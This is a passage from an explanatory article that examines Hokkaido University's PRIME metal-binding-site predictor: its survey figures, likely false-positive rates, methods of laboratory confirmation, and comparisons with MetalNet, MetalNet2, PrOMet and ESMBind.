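A protein without a metal record in the databases may still bind a metal, so a prediction in the PRIME survey may be correct even if no record supports it. Even a correct prediction may not be a discovery, since specialists may already know that close relatives of the protein bind metal.

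### Seventy-nine families or eleven

According to Hokkaido University's Japanese release, PRIME gave about 14.3% of the proteins a high probability of having a metal site. If Xu and Onoda took one protein from each family, that is 143 proteins. The two releases give different numbers for how many of the 143 were missing from the databases.

| Release | Share without a recorded metal site | Number of proteins | Share of the 143 |
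|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 7.9% of the whole (全体の7.9%) | 1,000 × 0.079 = 79 | 55% |
| English | "nearly 8% of these" | 143 × 0.079 = about 11 | About 8% |

The Japanese version is almost certainly correct. It gives the more exact figure, and "the whole" most naturally means all the proteins in the survey. It also fits the numbers better, since 79 out of 1,000 is exactly 7.9%, while no whole number of proteins out of 143 gives that percentage (eleven would be 7.7% and twelve 8.4%). Eleven proteins would also be too few to call a large hidden world. Adding "of these" to the English sentence probably changed its meaning by accident.

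On this reading, 64 of the 143 proteins already had a metal record and the other 79 did not. If the sample is representative, the same search of all 21,979 families in release 37.0 would find about 1,700 that are predicted to bind metal but have no metal record.

Hokkaido University does not name the databases that Xu and Onoda checked, and the choice could change the count considerably. A protein might have no metal site in its own UniProt entry although a relative in the same family has one in the PDB. That protein would look new if they checked UniProt but not the PDB.

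The university also says that Xu and Onoda analysed the families' amino-acid sequences, although PRIME needs a structure as well. They may have used AlphaFold models, which Onoda Lab warns may not show a site that forms only around the metal. Or they may have run only the sequence network, PRIME-seq. PRIME-probe would then not have filtered out false hits, and the survey would provide little evidence of the complete method's accuracy.

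PRIME's 14.3% is less than half the usual estimate that a third of proteins need a metal. This does not mean that PRIME missed more than half of the metalloproteins, because each Pfam family counts once, whether it has fifty members or a million, and a metalloprotein with three domains may bind its metal in only one. Aptekmann and colleagues found a similar difference when they grouped the PDB's protein chains by similarity. A third of PDB entries contained one of the metals they studied, but only 5,333 of the 42,085 groups (13%) consisted almost entirely of chains that touch a metal. In 28,578 groups (68%), there were almost no such chains, and the rest were mixed. Xu and Onoda may also have set a strict probability threshold, which would reduce the number of hits.

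### How many of the predictions could be false

Any program that searches many proteins without metals will flag some of them by mistake. To measure how often PrOMet does this, Park and colleagues tested it on 316 proteins with no metal in their PDB entries. At a probability threshold of 0.8, it predicted a metal-binding site in 26 of them, or 8.2%.

They also used AlphaFold 3 to place one zinc ion in each of the same proteins. The confidence score for the placement was at least 80 out of 100 in 45 proteins (14%) and at least 90 in 10 (3%).

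PrOMet's rate gives a rough idea of what could happen in a survey like Xu and Onoda's. Suppose that two thirds of the 1,000 families bind no metal, which is close to the 68% of PDB groups with almost none. Then

667 × 0.082 = about 55 false hits

Nearly all of these false alarms would be among the 79 unrecorded proteins, because a protein that binds no metal should not have a metal record. Only about 24 of the 79 would actually bind metal, though a small change in the false-alarm rate would change that number a lot.

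| False-alarm rate | False hits among 667 families | Real sites among the 79 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 72 |
| 3% | 20 | 59 |
| 5% | 33 | 46 |
| 8.2% (PrOMet's rate) | 55 | 24 |

The 8.2% is for a different program, and nobody appears to have published the equivalent figure for PRIME. PRIME's rate could be lower, especially if Xu and Onoda counted only very high probabilities. It could also be higher, because PRIME has a separate version for each of its 14 ions, and each can produce its own errors. If each version wrongly flagged 1% of metal-free proteins, and the errors were independent, a search for all 14 ions would flag 13% of them. In practice the errors would overlap, since a misleading cluster of cysteines could cause false positives in the zinc, iron and copper versions together.

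Some of PrOMet's 26 hits may not be false positives. Park and colleagues inspected them and found that most fell into two groups. In the first, the site looked capable of binding a metal, and the protein may have lost its ion or never been exposed to the right one before crystallization. In the second, PrOMet had probably misidentified which nitrogen in a histidine could bind a metal. Histidine's side chain has two nitrogens, and usually only the one without a hydrogen can bind. Most crystal structures do not show hydrogens, so the program has to predict which nitrogen is free. Park and colleagues thought that many of AlphaFold 3's sites were less plausible, and that it might have been reproducing structures from its training data.

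Disulfide bonds can also cause false hits. Two cysteines bonded to each other tend to be conserved together, just like two cysteines that hold a metal. Zhang and colleagues found that the first version of MetalNet often confused the two, and that adding a language model helped MetalNet2 distinguish them. PRIME-seq also uses a language model, and PRIME-probe should be able to detect a disulfide from the short distance between the sulfurs. However, Zhang and colleagues cite reports that AlphaFold2 sometimes draws a disulfide bond where the real protein has a metal, so an AlphaFold model could lead PRIME to reject a genuine site.

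Surveys of whole proteomes often don't report false alarms. Laveglia and colleagues ran their zinc predictor MoM2 on every *Escherichia coli* and human protein. At the strictest threshold, it flagged 106 of 139 known zinc proteins in *E. coli* and 187 of 243 in humans. They did not report how many other proteins it flagged, so these results measure recall but not precision. For PRIME, the number of unrecorded hits is public, but the share of known metalloproteins it found in the survey is not.

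### What would confirm a prediction

The 79 proteins are candidates until laboratory tests show that they bind metals. Hokkaido University reports no such tests and does not name the proteins in either release. The preprint's abstract mentions only case studies on AlphaFold models.

The first test is to produce one of the proteins, purify it and measure its metal content. A common method is inductively coupled plasma mass spectrometry, which breaks a sample into charged atoms in a very hot gas and counts them by mass. A ratio close to one metal atom per protein molecule suggests a single well-filled site, while a ratio of 0.05 could be contamination. A negative result is less conclusive, because a protein can lose a loosely bound ion during purification. Potassium and sodium are especially hard to test for, since laboratory solutions usually contain plenty of both.

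Detecting metal in a protein sample does not show where the metal binds. Researchers can test the binding site by replacing the residues that PRIME predicts hold the ion, usually with alanine, and measuring the metal again. If the prediction is right, the altered protein should contain much less metal. They also need to check that the altered protein still folds, because disrupting the whole structure would release the metal from any site.

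A new structure with the metal in place is the most direct evidence of where it binds, and X-ray absorption measurements on the crystal can help identify the metal. Even then, the protein might hold a different metal in its own cells. Snell and colleagues, for example, found nickel in a supposed iron enzyme. Showing that the protein needs the metal takes a further experiment, such as testing whether an enzyme stops working when the metal is removed and recovers when it is put back.

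These tests are slow, but running them on a random sample of 20 of the 79 proteins would give a useful estimate of how reliable the survey is. If 12 of the 20 bound a metal, for instance, the share among all 79 would probably be between 40% and 80%. The sample would have to be random, because picking the most convincing candidates would give a higher success rate.

### How other groups followed up their predictions

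MetalNet, which uses residues that evolve together to predict metal-binding sites, is the best example of a survey backed by laboratory work. In *Co-evolution-based prediction of metal-binding sites in proteomes by machine learning*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran it on the proteomes of four microbes and predicted 4,849 metalloproteins. According to Peking University, where the team works, structures of related proteins or entries in other databases support about half of these predictions.

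Cheng and colleagues then tested several proteins whose metal sites were not recorded in any database. One was CitX, an *E. coli* enzyme that does not resemble any known metalloprotein in sequence or structure. Biochemical tests and new crystal structures showed that it binds zinc. This is much stronger evidence than any database comparison, since the program could not have copied the site from a related metalloprotein. Roughly 2,400 predictions still have no other support, and a few successes do not show what share of them is correct.

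The follow-up for MetalNet2 was weaker. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the human, zebrafish, worm and yeast proteomes and predicted 15,645 metalloproteins, of which 5,021 (32%) had no support from structures or annotations. They highlighted two human proteins, Beclin-1, which helps cells break down and recycle their own parts, and FKTN, which is linked to heart muscle disease. They used AlphaFold 3 to model each protein with one metal ion, and the residues around the ion had a suitable shape in both. But AlphaFold 3 also placed zinc confidently in 45 of Park and colleagues' 316 proteins without recorded metals, so these modelled structures add only modest support.

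PRIME's unrecorded share is 55%, compared with 32% for MetalNet2. PRIME may find more new metalloproteins, or it may make more mistakes. The two surveys also drew on different proteins. Well-studied species such as humans and yeast have better records than a random selection of Pfam families, which includes many that nobody has studied.

ESMBind, a program from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, is closer to PRIME in design. It combines two Meta models, one that works from sequences and one that works from structures, then places the metal and adjusts the atoms to lower the calculated energy. Its developers applied it to *Colletotrichum sublineola*, a fungus that kills sorghum. According to the laboratory's *Scientists Use AI to Predict Protein Structure and Function*, they identified around 140 candidate proteins that the fungus might secrete during infection.

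The developers ran 142 uncharacterized proteins through ESMBind, according to the abstract of the ESMBind paper, *Predicting metal-binding proteins and structures*. The abstract does not say how many of these were predicted to bind metal, so the figure of 140 is not a count of new metalloproteins. It also notes that predicted metalloproteins still need validation by experiment. Xin Dai, one of the developers, calls ESMBind "a screening tool" that reduces the number of proteins to test in the laboratory, a description that would also suit PRIME's survey.

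An earlier program used the sequences of seven proteins from the virus that causes COVID-19 to predict 20 zinc sites, and Laveglia and colleagues report that experiments have confirmed 17 of them. The other three are unconfirmed but may still be correct, so the success rate is at least 85%. That rate probably does not apply to Pfam families in general, because zinc is one of the easiest metals to predict and few proteins have been studied as much as this virus's.

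### Drugs and new enzymes

Hokkaido University hopes that PRIME will help researchers develop drugs against metal-dependent proteins and design enzymes for industry, but the university gives no example of a drug or enzyme that PRIME has helped produce.

The argument that PRIME could help drug discovery is reasonable. Some medicines work by attaching to a metal ion in an enzyme, as the blood-pressure drug captopril does with zinc. Chemists looking for a similar drug need to know where the metal sits, and PRIME could save them early work by suggesting a location when a protein's only available structure is an AlphaFold model. They would still have to show that the metal is there, that blocking the protein treats the disease, and that a drug can reach this metal without disabling the many other enzymes that use the same kind.

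In its English release, the university also mentions zinc deficiency, which weakens immunity, and iron deficiency, which causes anaemia. These are less closely connected to PRIME, because doctors can already treat both without knowing where the metal binds in each protein. A better list of metalloproteins might help explain which processes fail first.

In enzyme design, PRIME could check whether a proposed protein has a convincing metal site before anyone makes it. Park and colleagues suggest the same use for PrOMet. However, designed proteins may be harder for PRIME than natural ones because they have no evolutionary history for PRIME-seq to draw on. PRIME might therefore never place probes near the intended site. A test on designed metalloproteins with known structures would show how serious this problem is, but Hokkaido University does not mention one.

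A correctly predicted binding site would also not be enough to make a working enzyme. In a zinc finger, four residues surround the zinc, leaving no room for another molecule to react. An enzyme usually needs an open position on the metal, and the surrounding residues must hold the reacting molecule at the right angle. PRIME predicts whether and where an ion binds, so designers would need other methods to predict whether the site can catalyse a reaction.

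Brookhaven National Laboratory has similar plans for ESMBind, including its use for proteins that could extract rare earth elements from mine waste. Xu and Onoda also plan to extend PRIME to rarer metals, but few binding sites for these metals are known, so a program has few examples to learn from. Laboratory tests of new candidates could supply some of the missing examples.
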